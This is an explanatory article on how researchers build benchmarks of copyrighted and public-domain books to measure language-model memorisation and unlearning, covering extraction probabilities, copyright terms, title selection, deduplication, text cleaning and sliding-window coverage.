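# Benchmarks of copyrighted books for measuring memorisation and unlearning in language models

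## What is a book benchmark meant to measure?

A book benchmark is a collection of published books, mostly novels, that researchers use to test language models. They measure how much of each book a model can reproduce, and whether a developer's attempt to stop it from doing so has worked. Most of the books are in copyright, since the pressure to answer these questions comes largely from authors and publishers. Researchers often add older books that are out of copyright for comparison.

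### How a model predicts text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and 50 tokens are about 37 English words. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). Software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

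The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. During training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, the training corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. For Llama 1 and Llama 2, two models Meta released in 2023, about two thirds of the corpus came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia and two collections of books.

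Every corpus also has a training cutoff, the date after which the developer added nothing to it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) took July 2024 as the cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.1, so a novel first published in 2025 could not have been in its training data.

### Memorisation and extraction

Training mostly stores general information in a model's weights, such as grammar, facts and genre conventions, but it sometimes stores a particular passage too. Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a specific training text, so that the model gives that text unusually high probability. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised text in its output. Memorisation is a technical term here, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, warn against comparing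 it to a student preparing for an exam.

Cooper and Grimmelmann offer lawyers a four-part definition of memorisation. A model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This excludes plot summaries, which are not near-exact copies; stock phrases, which are not substantial portions; and pastiches of an author's style, which do not match any specific text.

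A model can memorise text without any user ever obtaining it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) addresses a suit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over its use of their books. The judge assumed, without finding as fact, that the trained models had memorised the books almost verbatim. But Anthropic had put filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

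A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a book, but a successful one is strong evidence that it has, if the match is long enough and the prompt did not give the text away. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens as the standard minimum, because a shorter match may be a coincidence. Its example of a prompt that gives the text away is "Repeat after me" followed by the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A chatbot will return that sentence whether or not it has memorised it.

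### The probability of a passage

Suppose a researcher takes a passage of 100 tokens from a novel, about 74 words, and splits it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prompt and the last 50 are the target. Anyone who has the model's weights can score the target without generating any text. It is enough to run the true passage through the model once and read off, at each position in the target, the probability that the model gave to the token that stands in the book. The probability of the whole target is the product of those 50 numbers:

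P(target | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first target token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first target token, and so on. If each of the 50 target tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole target has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

That value is very high compared with others, although it looks small and could lead a reader to think the model has not memorised the passage.

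| Probability of each target token | Probability of the whole target | Average number of attempts for one exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000000000009% | about 1.1 quadrillion |

A model that gave the right token a 50% chance at every step would be very good at predicting prose, but it would still almost never produce 50 consecutive tokens of a novel. Cooper and colleagues count a target as extracted when the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1% (the third row of the table). They chose this threshold as scientific evidence of memorisation. They point out that copyright law might need a different one, since a text that takes a thousand attempts to obtain may pose little practical risk.

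Because a target's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, longer targets score lower. At 0.9 per token, a target of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 0.003%, so scores are comparable only between targets of the same length. A single unlikely token can also lower the score sharply. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.001 and is certain of the other 49, the target is exactly at the 0.1% threshold. Cooper and colleagues also restricted the choice at each step to the 40 likeliest tokens, so one token outside the 40 reduces the target's probability to zero. A model that reproduces a page with one changed adjective can therefore score zero on the target that contains the adjective, and counts of exact matches tend to underestimate memorisation.

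### Unlearning

Cooper and Grimmelmann describe several ways a developer can keep a memorised book from reaching users. The system around the model can refuse certain prompts or check each output against a database of copyrighted works. Both measures leave the model's weights unchanged. The developer can also change the model itself.

Unlearning is a change of that last kind, which alters a trained model so that the model behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have obtained by retraining from scratch on the same corpus without the text in question. Retraining a large model for every author who objects would be too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights to approximate that result.

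A model retrained without the book would still continue ordinary English sentences sensibly, and it might well name the characters, since their names appear in reviews and encyclopedias. Driving the probability of the book's text to zero would therefore go too far. This is why a test of unlearning needs both a forget set, the texts the method is told to remove, and a retain set, the texts on which the model should behave as before.

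### Copyright and the public domain

Copyright gives an author or publisher the exclusive right to copy a work for a limited time. The work then enters the public domain, and anyone may copy it. In the United States, copyright in books from before 1978 lasts at most 95 years from publication, a total that the US Copyright Office traces to a 20-year extension in 1998. Works enter the public domain on 1 January, so books from 1930 became free to copy at the start of 2026. Emory University's *Works from 1930 enter the US public domain* (2026) lists William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* and Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* among them. For works created since 1978, US copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

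Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC* (2006), copyright in a book lasts for 70 years after the author's death, counted from the following 1 January, regardless of when the book was published. The same novel can therefore be in copyright in the EU and in the public domain in the United States, or the reverse. George Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1949 and died in 1950, so the book has been in the public domain in the EU since 2021 but stays in US copyright until the end of 2044. Christie died in 1976, so *The Murder at the Vicarage*, which is in the public domain in the United States, stays in copyright in the EU until the end of 2046. A "public domain" label in a benchmark therefore needs to include a jurisdiction and a year.

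Even within the United States, a book's publication date does not always show whether it is under copyright. Books first published there before 1964 needed a renewal to keep their copyright for the full term, and Project Gutenberg estimates that more than 85% of registered books were never renewed. Many forgotten novels from the 1940s are therefore already in the public domain. Each translation also has its own copyright, so a recent English translation of a nineteenth-century Russian novel can be under copyright even though the original is not.

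### Two collections of books

Project Gutenberg is a volunteer library of free electronic books that Michael Hart started in 1971. It takes only books in the US public domain, which generally means books at least 95 years old. Volunteers choose what to add and have mostly chosen novels in English. The library encourages people to copy its texts to as many other sites and computers as possible, so a corpus gathered from the web may contain many copies of the same Gutenberg novel.

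Books3 is a collection of pirated books, most of them in copyright. In the Anthropic case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California put its size at 196,640 books and noted that most of the file names identify the book. Meta used both Books3 and Project Gutenberg to train Llama 1 and Llama 2, so anyone who studies those models can look up whether a given novel was in their training data, which nobody outside the company can do for many other models. Cooper and colleagues, for example, didn't have this information for Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and had to infer from extracted passages that these models had been trained on at least parts of some of the same books.

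### Why researchers test book by book

Developers value books as training data because they are, in the words of an expert witness for Meta, "long but consistent". Their length also makes them useful for testing memorisation. Even *The Great Gatsby*, a short novel, can be divided into several hundred separate passages of 100 tokens, enough to show whether a model has memorised the whole text or only a famous page. A run of 50 tokens from the middle of a novel's chapter usually occurs only in that book and its copies, unless it contains a line famous enough for other people to quote, so a match points to a particular work. A copyright notice is less useful because thousands of books share its wording.

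The other reason is legal. By Lemley and Cooper's count, more than a hundred lawsuits alleging copyright infringement by generative AI were pending in 2026, and a court hearing one has to deal with particular works. In the case against Meta, the US District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that its ruling affected only the thirteen authors who had sued. The parties disputed how much of those authors' books Llama could reproduce, and the judge wrote, in a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, that it could reproduce no more than 50 words of any of them.

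Whether a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it remains unsettled. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court decided the opposite about an image generator and a photo agency's pictures. When Lemley and Cooper wrote, US courts had not yet faced the question. A good deal hangs on it, because US law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies. (Lemley has represented both Meta and Anthropic in such cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

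An average over all the training data can hide the memorisation of whole books. Cooper and colleagues, who tested 200 books from Books3, estimated that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences in the collection as a whole. Yet the same model had memorised nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If a model memorised six out of 1,000 equally long books in full and nothing of the rest, it would score 0.6%, and so would a model that memorised a page or two of every book. The two cases are very different for the six books' writers and for a judge.

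### How researchers build a benchmark

Once results are reported by book, the choice of books matters a great deal. Construction usually runs in this order:

1. Researchers collect title lists, which are public lists of books such as bestsellers or prize winners.
2. They merge the lists and remove repeated titles and editions, a step called deduplication. A novel that sold well and also won a prize should count once. The titles that remain form the sampling frame, the full set from which they will draw.
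3. They draw a sample from the frame. A random draw supports conclusions about the whole frame, while titles picked by hand support conclusions about those titles.
4. They obtain the texts and check what each file contains. The Books3 file of the first *Harry Potter* novel, for instance, ends with the opening chapter of the second.
5. They cut the texts into test items, the sentences, passages or questions on which they score the model.
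6. They add controls. A public-domain control is a book out of copyright that they test in the same way as the copyrighted ones. A positive control is a text that the model is known or expected to reproduce, and it shows that the test can detect memorisation at all. A negative control is a text that the model cannot have seen, and it shows how often the test gives a false alarm.

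## How are the books chosen?

A benchmark supports conclusions only about books that could have entered it, which depends on the title lists used to build it. The best-documented merge of several lists is in *Tell, Don't Show* (Lucy, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), which used the books for a different purpose, testing software that finds literary themes. For the years 1923 to 2021, it combined Pulitzer Prize nominees, American bestsellers, books taught in US high schools, works by Black authors from the Black Book Interactive Project, and English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Older books from Project Gutenberg brought the total to about 50,700 distinct titles.

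Benchmarks of copying usually draw from a much smaller pool of books. *SHIELD* (2024), a study of defences against copyright infringement by language models, combines Wikipedia's list of best-selling books with a list of the best books of the nineteenth century from Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text, uses the same Wikipedia page and a Goodreads list for the twenty-first century.

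### What each list favours

The books on a bestseller list depend on the period it covers. An annual list includes novels that sold for one season and that few people remember, while an all-time list favours books that have stayed in print for decades. Wikipedia's all-time list also includes nonfiction. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) used it in *LLMs and Memorization*, and so tested models on a self-help book, *You Can Heal Your Life*.

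Prize lists favour literary fiction, and each prize has its own entry rules (the Pulitzer is for American authors). Lists of nominees include more little-read books than lists of winners. Study guides cover the books that teachers assign, which students then quote in essays and on websites. Project Gutenberg's download ranking covers only free, mostly old books and changes from day to day.

Reader rankings depend on who the readers are. Mazières and Poibeau (2025), who describe an open catalogue of ebooks in *MajinBook*, report that Goodreads users are predominantly white, female and based in the United States, and that their ratings go back only to 2006. An older novel's score there shows how much people read it now, which may have little to do with its reputation when published.

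A less common method is to choose books by the number of copies in libraries. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024), a study of literary quality, uses 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, favouring those that many libraries hold. The set includes both novels by Nobel laureates and science-fiction classics, since libraries buy both.

Adding more lists does not help much if they all measure the same kind of success. *Speak, Memory* (2023), an early study of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised, used deliberately varied sources: 91 novels from before 1923, 90 Pulitzer nominees, 101 novels by Black authors, 99 works of genre fiction and a group of novels from the wider English-speaking world. The models had memorised a lot from the old novels and little from the last group or the books by Black authors. A sample of bestsellers would not have shown this contrast.

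### From entries to works

Several entries in a merged file can refer to the same book. The usual first step is to normalise them by putting every author's name in the same order, converting the text to lower case, and removing accents, punctuation and series notes. "Rowling, J.K., Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone (Book 1)" and "J. K. Rowling, Harry Potter and the sorcerer's stone" then become identical.

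Very short titles cause false matches. When Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) searched for Gutenberg novels with a plot summary on Wikipedia for *Attention Flows*, they dropped all one-word titles because these often led to unrelated pages. The search gave them 80 novels. They added 70 more, partly from an existing dataset of book summaries, and these included one-word titles such as *Kim* and *Carmilla*.

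Normalising names and titles does not settle what counts as one book. Mazières and Poibeau distinguish the *work*, the abstract text, from the *edition*, a specific published version. They gathered 1,225,390 editions from Goodreads lists, awards, shelves and genres. These represented 990,010 works, so nearly a fifth of the entries were repeats. The works had about 11.3 million editions in total, or about eleven each on average. An ISBN identifies an edition, so merging lists by ISBN alone leaves many duplicates. *BookReconciler* (Miller and Sinykin, 2025) presents a tool that looks up a spreadsheet of titles and authors in library catalogues and groups the editions of each work. The user decides some cases, such as whether a translation belongs to the same work.

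In a memorisation benchmark, whether two versions of a book count as one depends on how much wording they share. A British and an American edition of a novel are nearly the same text, so they should count once, although researchers need to record which one they used. Two English translations of *Anna Karenina* tell the same story in different words, and a model could have memorised one and not the other. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by using only books originally written in English.

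Some books have different titles in different countries. Philip Pullman's *Northern Lights* is *The Golden Compass* in the United States. Standardising capitals and punctuation will not match these titles, so someone has to already know they are the same book, check a catalogue, or compare the texts.

Omnibus volumes are harder to match because each overlaps only partly with the individual books it contains. The 200 books that Cooper and colleagues took from Books3 include *The Chronicles of Narnia* as a single entry, while Mueller and colleagues tested *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, one of the seven Narnia novels. Merging the two collections by title would count that novel twice. The same can happen with shorter works. For example, the book list in *Bridging the Copyright Gap* includes Stephen King's *Rita Hayworth and Shawshank Redemption*, a novella that first appeared in the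 collection *Different Seasons*.

Books in one series are different works, so deduplication keeps them all. But they share an author, characters and readers, and a model that has memorised one has probably seen the others often too. Mueller and colleagues allowed one book per series. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* includes at least two of Stieg Larsson's Millennium novels. *SUV*, a study of unlearning by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), has a collection of 500 famous books that includes the *Harry Potter* series. Its seven novels hardly matter there, at 1.4% of the books, but they would be more than a third of a collection of 20.

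### Comparing the texts themselves

Once researchers have the texts, they can check for duplicates that the titles did not reveal. Pethe, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *STONYBOOK*, a collection of 49,207 novels, removed duplicates by title, author and similarity of content. A common measure of similarity is the Jaccard overlap. Break each text into a set of small pieces, then divide the number of pieces that occur in both texts by the number that occur in at least one:

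J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In an invented example, a British edition has the sentence "The grey ship left the island at dawn on Monday", and the American edition has the same sentence with "gray". If the pieces are single words, each sentence has nine different ones. Eight are in both sentences and ten are in at least one, so J = 8/10 = 0.8. If the pieces are runs of three consecutive words, each sentence has eight, two of which contain the changed word. Six runs are in both sentences and ten are in at least one, so J = 6/10 = 0.6. A threshold for J therefore means little unless the researchers also say what the pieces are.

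Comparing every pair in a large library this way would take too long, so Mazières and Poibeau used a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same piece. MinHash passes all the pieces of a book through one such function and keeps the smallest number. The probability that two books have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard overlap. Repeating this with 128 functions gives each book a signature of 128 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures match estimates the books' overlap, with a typical error of about 0.035 when the true value is 0.8. Mazières and Poibeau grouped files with an estimated overlap of at least 0.8, a threshold that allows for small differences between editions.

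The measure does poorly with omnibus volumes. If a volume contains three novels of equal length, it shares only about a third of its three-word runs with any one of them, so J is about 0.33 and the pair falls far below the threshold. Dividing the number of shared runs by the size of the smaller set works better in this case, because it gives 1 when the shorter book is wholly inside the longer one. Title matching can also fail with omnibus volumes. When Mazières and Poibeau checked 24 uncertain matches between ebook files and Goodreads titles, they found two errors, one of which matched a single book to a three-book set.

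### Eligibility filters

The filters applied after deduplication often remove more titles than deduplication does. Lucy and colleagues kept 732 books from 50,700 titles, or 1.4%. They included only books with passages that they could match to quotations on Goodreads or on the study-guide sites SparkNotes and LitCharts, because the sites had labelled those quotations by theme. This suited their purpose, but in a memorisation benchmark the same filter would bias the selection towards books that people quote online, and quoted passages are the ones a model is most likely to have seen many times.

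Mueller and colleagues wanted popular books, half of them in copyright, so that they could compare how much of each half a chatbot would reproduce. Their selection ran as follows:

1. They started from Wikipedia's list of best-selling books, as it stood in January 2024.
2. They kept books originally written in English.
3. They removed picture books and allowed one book per series.
4. They counted a book as copyrighted unless its author had died before 1954, under the EU's 70-year rule.
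5. For the public-domain half, they added titles from Gutenberg's ranking of popular downloads.

The final set contains 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books by 38 authors, with 4.9 million tokens in total. None of the books were chosen at random. Women wrote 11 of the 40, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the set underrepresents contemporary writing by non-Western and minority authors. This is almost unavoidable when books are chosen from a list of all-time bestsellers.

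It is easy to misjudge whether a book is in copyright. The *SHIELD* researchers sorted their books by hand and needed a third category for those in the public domain only in some countries. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* describes its books as still protected, but the list includes *Peter Pan*. J. M. Barrie published the novel in 1911 and died in 1937, so unless the researchers used a later adaptation, the text is in the public domain in both the United States and the European Union.

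Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) described a longer selection process in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. Their collection, BookPAGE, covers fiction from 1950 to 2019. They built it to study social bias, but the procedure would work just as well for a memorisation benchmark. They took each year's bestselling novels from the trade magazine Publishers Weekly and kept the 647 that they could find online. They then excluded 69 titles, mostly novels that had been bestsellers in more than one year, along with picture books and other unusual formats. The 1950s and the 2010s lost at least 30 titles each, so they added 15 from the New York Times lists. That left 593 books, between 64 and 97 per decade.

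Both the additions and the first cut affect what the sample represents. The books for the 1950s and 2010s now come partly from a different list from those for the other decades, and the 647 titles already exclude every bestseller that wasn't available online. Measuring what such a filter excludes is slow. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (2020), a study of which English novels have digital copies, the researchers had to search each digital library separately and check that every volume of a multivolume novel was there, so they used a random sample to save time.

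### One chance per title

The order of deduplication and sampling matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team has a bestseller list of 40 titles, a prize list of 30 and a study-guide list of 30. Eleven titles are on both the bestseller and prize lists, nine on both the bestseller and study-guide lists, and ten on both the prize and study-guide lists. These figures include five titles that are on all three lists. The number of distinct titles is then:

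40 + 30 + 30 − 11 − 9 − 10 + 5 = 75

The team wants 15 books. If it draws from the 100 entries before removing duplicates, a title counts once for each list it is on. For a title on three lists, the probability that 15 draws miss all three entries is (85 × 84 × 83) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 61%, so it has a 39% chance of being chosen. If the team removes duplicates first, each of the 75 titles has a 20% chance.

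| Lists that include the title | Number of titles | Chance of selection, sampling first | Chance of selection, deduplicating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55 | 15% | 20% |
| Two | 15 | 28% | 20% |
| Three | 5 | 39% | 20% |

Sampling before deduplication selects an average of 1.9 of the five titles that are on all three lists, compared with 1.0 when sampling afterwards. These five are likely to be the most famous books in the frame, so the benchmark would probably overstate how much a model has memorised of a typical book. The draw can also pick the same title twice, which leaves the team with fewer than 15 different books. The team can deliberately give famous books a higher chance of selection if it records the chances and corrects for them when it calculates averages.

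### Random, stratified and hand-picked samples

A small random sample can still miss the books that matter most. In the example above, a random draw of 15 from the 75 titles has a 32% chance of including none of the five on all three lists.

Chance also affects the size of a sample. Xu and colleagues report 3.46 million "sentences" (fixed-size chunks of text) for their 500 books, or about 6,900 per book. The 50 books they drew at random from these have 476,000, or about 9,500 per book, so the draw happened to favour long books. Theirs is one of the few recent book collections with a published count of this kind, but they name no title lists and give no selection rules beyond fame. The random subset can therefore represent only the 500 books, not any larger set.

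In a stratified sample, researchers divide the frame into groups, or strata, and draw a set number of books from each, so that small groups aren't underrepresented by chance. *Memorization* (2025), a study of Meta's Llama 3 models, chose 32 Gutenberg books based on whether Gutenberg had added them before or after the models' training cutoff and how many Goodreads ratings they had.

An average over strata needs weights. Suppose the team in the example draws five titles from each row of the table and finds that a model has memorised 2% of the text of books on one list, 10% for two lists and 40% for three. The plain average is 17%. Weighting each row by its number of titles gives:

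(55 × 2% + 15 × 10% + 5 × 40%) / 75 = 6.1%

The second figure describes the frame, and the first describes only the sample.

Strata can also make a sample resemble a whole literature. *Common Library 1.0* (2019) is a collection of Victorian novels matched to all the novels of the period by year of publication and author's gender. It includes Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* as well as little-known novels such as *The Naggletons* and *Jem Peterkin's Daughter*. Memorisation benchmarks made from bestseller lists do not have this range.

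Hand-picking is still the most common method for small studies. Gerlach and Font-Clos (2018), in *A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language*, complained that most research on Gutenberg texts used no more than about 20 books, and that *Moby Dick* was in virtually every study. Newer studies also use few books. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses ten public-domain books, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses four, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) takes most of its test sentences from six. *Pride and Prejudice* is in all three. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some of the same books.

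One well-chosen novel is enough to prove that a model can reproduce a novel, and researchers have to pick positive controls by hand anyway. But they can't use a hand-picked set to estimate a rate, such as the share of prize-winning novels that a model has memorised.

### Obtaining the texts

Madhusudan and colleagues bought their books or used institutional licences, and used ISBNs to get the right editions. Public-domain books are also available from large free sources other than Gutenberg. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) provides the scanned text of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library.

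Scanning introduces errors when software misreads a letter. Lucy and colleagues scanned their newer books from print, and on excerpts from 20 of them they estimated an error rate of 0.0049, about one wrong character in 200. For finding themes that is excellent. For a test of exact reproduction it is a serious problem. In the collection of Mueller and colleagues a token averages 4.5 characters, so a target of 50 tokens has about 224. If errors fall independently, the probability that such a target contains none is:

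(1 − 0.0049)²²⁴ ≈ 33%

Two thirds of the targets would then contain at least one error, and a model that had memorised the correct text would fail on them. In practice errors cluster on bad pages, so more of the targets would be clean. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.0096, so the share of clean targets could be anywhere from 96% to 12%. Mazières and Poibeau avoided scans by using only files that began as ebooks, but this favours recent books and older ones that a publisher had thought worth reissuing.

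Books3 is particularly useful for testing models that were trained on it, because the test text then matches the training text, including the edition, typing errors and stray pages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* takes its four public-domain books from Books3 for tests on Llama models, although cleaner copies were easy to find elsewhere. Apart from being pirated, Books3 has the disadvantage of covering some periods better than others. It contains 92% of the BookPAGE novels from the 1990s and 2000s but only 59% of those from the 1950s, so a benchmark limited to Books3 would omit many older bestsellers.

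### Removing front and back matter

A book file usually contains text besides the book itself, such as a copyright page, a table of contents, an author biography, advertisements or a chapter of another novel. Project Gutenberg files also include a long licence. Much of this text recurs across files, and a model is more likely to memorise text that exists in many copies. If a benchmark includes these pages, a model that has memorised only the publisher's standard text can appear to have memorised the novel.

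The simplest remedy is a fixed cut. *Memorization* discarded the first 2,000 and last 5,000 tokens of every book. In the collection of Hicke and colleagues, this would remove 5% of a novel of average length (about 147,000 tokens) but 72% of the shortest (9,780 tokens). A proportional cut removes the same share of every book. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* skipped the first and last tenth of each novel, though mainly because people quote famous opening lines so often that a model's score on them shows little about the rest of the book.

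Both methods remove some of the story. Pethe and colleagues instead used a classifier that other researchers had built to mark front and back matter in scanned books. Madhusudan and colleagues removed everything except the core narrative, which shortened their books by only about 2% on average.

Too much cleaning can also distort results. Hicke and colleagues lightly standardised the punctuation of their novels, which is harmless in a study of plot summaries. In a test of exact reproduction, though, the same change could lower the score of a text that the model has memorised perfectly, because many models encode curly and straight quotation marks as different tokens.

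### What researchers can release

Other researchers need to know exactly which texts a benchmark contains, but they usually cannot get copies of copyrighted books. Hicke and colleagues could publish their cleaned novels because all 150 are in the public domain in the United States. The *SHIELD* researchers published their list of titles and offer the texts on request for research. Xu and colleagues offer only the titles, also on request, so readers cannot see which 500 books the results cover.

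A title alone is not enough to rebuild a benchmark, since it could refer to any of a dozen editions. Pethe and colleagues released catalogue numbers that identify specific scanned copies of their books in HathiTrust, a digital library run by research libraries. However, researchers can analyse the copyrighted copies only inside a secure computing environment, and Mazières and Poibeau report that the centre running it was due to lose its funding at the end of 2026.

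Benchmark builders can also release positions, for example "tokens 41,201 to 41,300" of a given edition. Anyone who owns that edition can then extract the same test items if the cleaning code and the method of splitting text into tokens are public. A hash of the cleaned file lets them check the result without seeing the original. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single comma differs, so it can only confirm an identical copy. The MinHash signatures that Mazières and Poibeau released for their ebook files can show that two files are nearly the same.

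Even a collection of free texts needs a fixed version, because Gutenberg keeps adding books and gives separate numbers to different editions of the same book. Two teams that download "all of Gutenberg" a year apart will have different collections. Gerlach and Font-Clos therefore published a copy of their corpus frozen on 18 July 2018, along with the code to build a new one.

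## How is a book cut into test items, and how many are enough?

Once a team has clean texts, it has to turn each into items that a model can pass or fail. An average-length novel in Hicke and colleagues' collection yields about 1,470 separate passages of 100 tokens. A benchmark can test all of those passages, a random few, or single sentences. It can also ask about the plot instead of the wording, and a pass means something different in each case.

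### Sentences

Sentences are natural test items because anyone can read and count them, and they do not depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens. They are also easy to look up in a training corpus. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* looked them up for OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public training data, using an index that returns the number of exact copies of any string. When the study lengthened strings from the middle of a novel to 40 words, most still had the same number of copies. A minority lost about nine tenths of their copies somewhere past 25 words because the copies differed in formatting, and a paragraph of 140 words usually had no exact copy at all. The study therefore used sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to belong to one book and short enough for exact matching to find their copies.

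Those sentences have only about 14 to 22 tokens. A sentence needs about 37 words to reach the customary 50 tokens, and most sentences in novels are shorter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that false alarms are more common with short targets because models can guess them more easily. Short targets also reach a fixed probability threshold more easily. To reach a threshold of 0.1%, a target of 50 tokens needs an average probability of about 87% per token, but one of 18 tokens (about 13 words) needs only 0.001^(1/18), or about 68%.

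If a benchmark applied the 0.1% threshold to sentences of every length, short sentences would pass more easily than long ones. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* removes this bias by averaging over the tokens in each sentence, but a short match is still weaker evidence than a long one.

Dialogue causes a different problem because its punctuation can be ambiguous. In the invented line *"Has he gone?" she asked. "Yes."*, the question mark ends the quotation but not the sentence. *SATZ*, an early system for finding sentence boundaries, already had to deal with this ambiguity. Errors may be rare, though. In response to a complaint that one popular tool split dialogue wrongly, *Can Sentiment Analysis Reveal Structure in a Plotless Novel?* (2019) checked sentences of more than 500 characters. It found a single error in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* and a few in Dickens, mainly caused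 by his double dashes. However, checking long sentences can only find places where the tool failed to split the text, not dialogue that it cut into pieces. Even perfect splitting leaves "Yes." as a test item. Setting a minimum length removes such items, but also removes much of a novel's dialogue.

People also quote some sentences so often that a model can learn them without the book. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* found that sentences from the middle of novels typically had tens of copies in OLMo 2's corpus, while twelve famous lines had a median of 1,192. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear widely online.

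### Passages of a fixed length

The usual alternative is to cut passages of 100 tokens regardless of sentence boundaries, and use the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the last 50 as the target. A passage may start mid-sentence, but every target has the same length, so the same threshold can be used for all of them.

Cooper and colleagues used such passages to estimate how much of the entire Books3 dataset various models had memorised. They drew 4,000 books at random and took ten non-overlapping passages from each, 40,000 in all. They repeated this twice with other books to see how much the results varied. Each passage began at a space, since starting in the middle of a word produces unusual tokens.

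Ten passages contain 1,000 tokens, or 0.7% of a novel of average length in the collection of Hicke and colleagues. If a model can reproduce 2% of a book's passages, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten random passages include none of them. It takes 149 passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample of 40,000 can therefore give a good average for Books3 but provide almost no information about most of its individual books.

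Prompt length also affects the score. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, using 50-token targets in both cases. Scores from benchmarks with different prompt lengths are therefore not comparable.

### The sliding window

To measure a whole book, researchers could lay the passages end to end. But half of the text would then serve only as prompts, and a model might fail on a passage that it would have reproduced from a slightly different starting point. Cooper and colleagues instead let the passages overlap:

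1. They take 800 characters from the start of the file, convert them to tokens and keep the first 100. This is usually 300 to 400 characters of text.
2. They give the model the first 50 tokens as the prompt and compute the probability of the other 50.
3. They move 10 characters forward and do the same again, until they reach the end of the book.

*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so starting a new passage every 10 characters yields about 27,000 passages, compared with fewer than 800 if they were laid end to end. Each target covers roughly 175 characters, so almost every character in the novel is in about 17 targets. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers count positions in characters, which makes character 100,000 the same place in the book for every model.

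The test items overlap so much because researchers usually don't know how the developer split the book during training, so they can't tell where a good starting point would be. The study also tested steps of 1, 50 and 100 characters. The 10-character step found slightly less memorisation than the 1-character step but used a tenth of the compute.

Since the targets overlap, counting them would count the same text many times. Coverage avoids this. It is the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one extracted target:

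coverage = (characters inside at least one extracted target) / (characters in the book)

Suppose a text has 1,000 characters and a model reproduces two targets, one from character 301 to 480 and the other from 311 to 490. Together they cover 190 characters, so coverage is 19%. Adding up their lengths would give 36%.

Coverage can still be much higher than the share of passages that a model reproduces. In an extreme case, a model that reproduced 27 widely separated targets of 175 characters each in *The Great Gatsby* would reproduce 0.1% of the passages but cover 1.7% of the book. A model that reproduces one target usually reproduces its neighbours too, so the gap is normally smaller, but it is not safe to compare one study's coverage with another's success rate on random passages.

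The window also keeps the rule that every token must match. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a famous sentence in *The Great Gatsby*. Given the first part of the sentence, Meta's Llama 1 13B, a 2023 model, had a 14.3% probability of continuing with the exact text and a 14.8% probability of producing the same words with an ellipsis in place of the final full stop. A third version with two small differences had a probability of 6.7%. Counting all three raises the probability to 35.8%.

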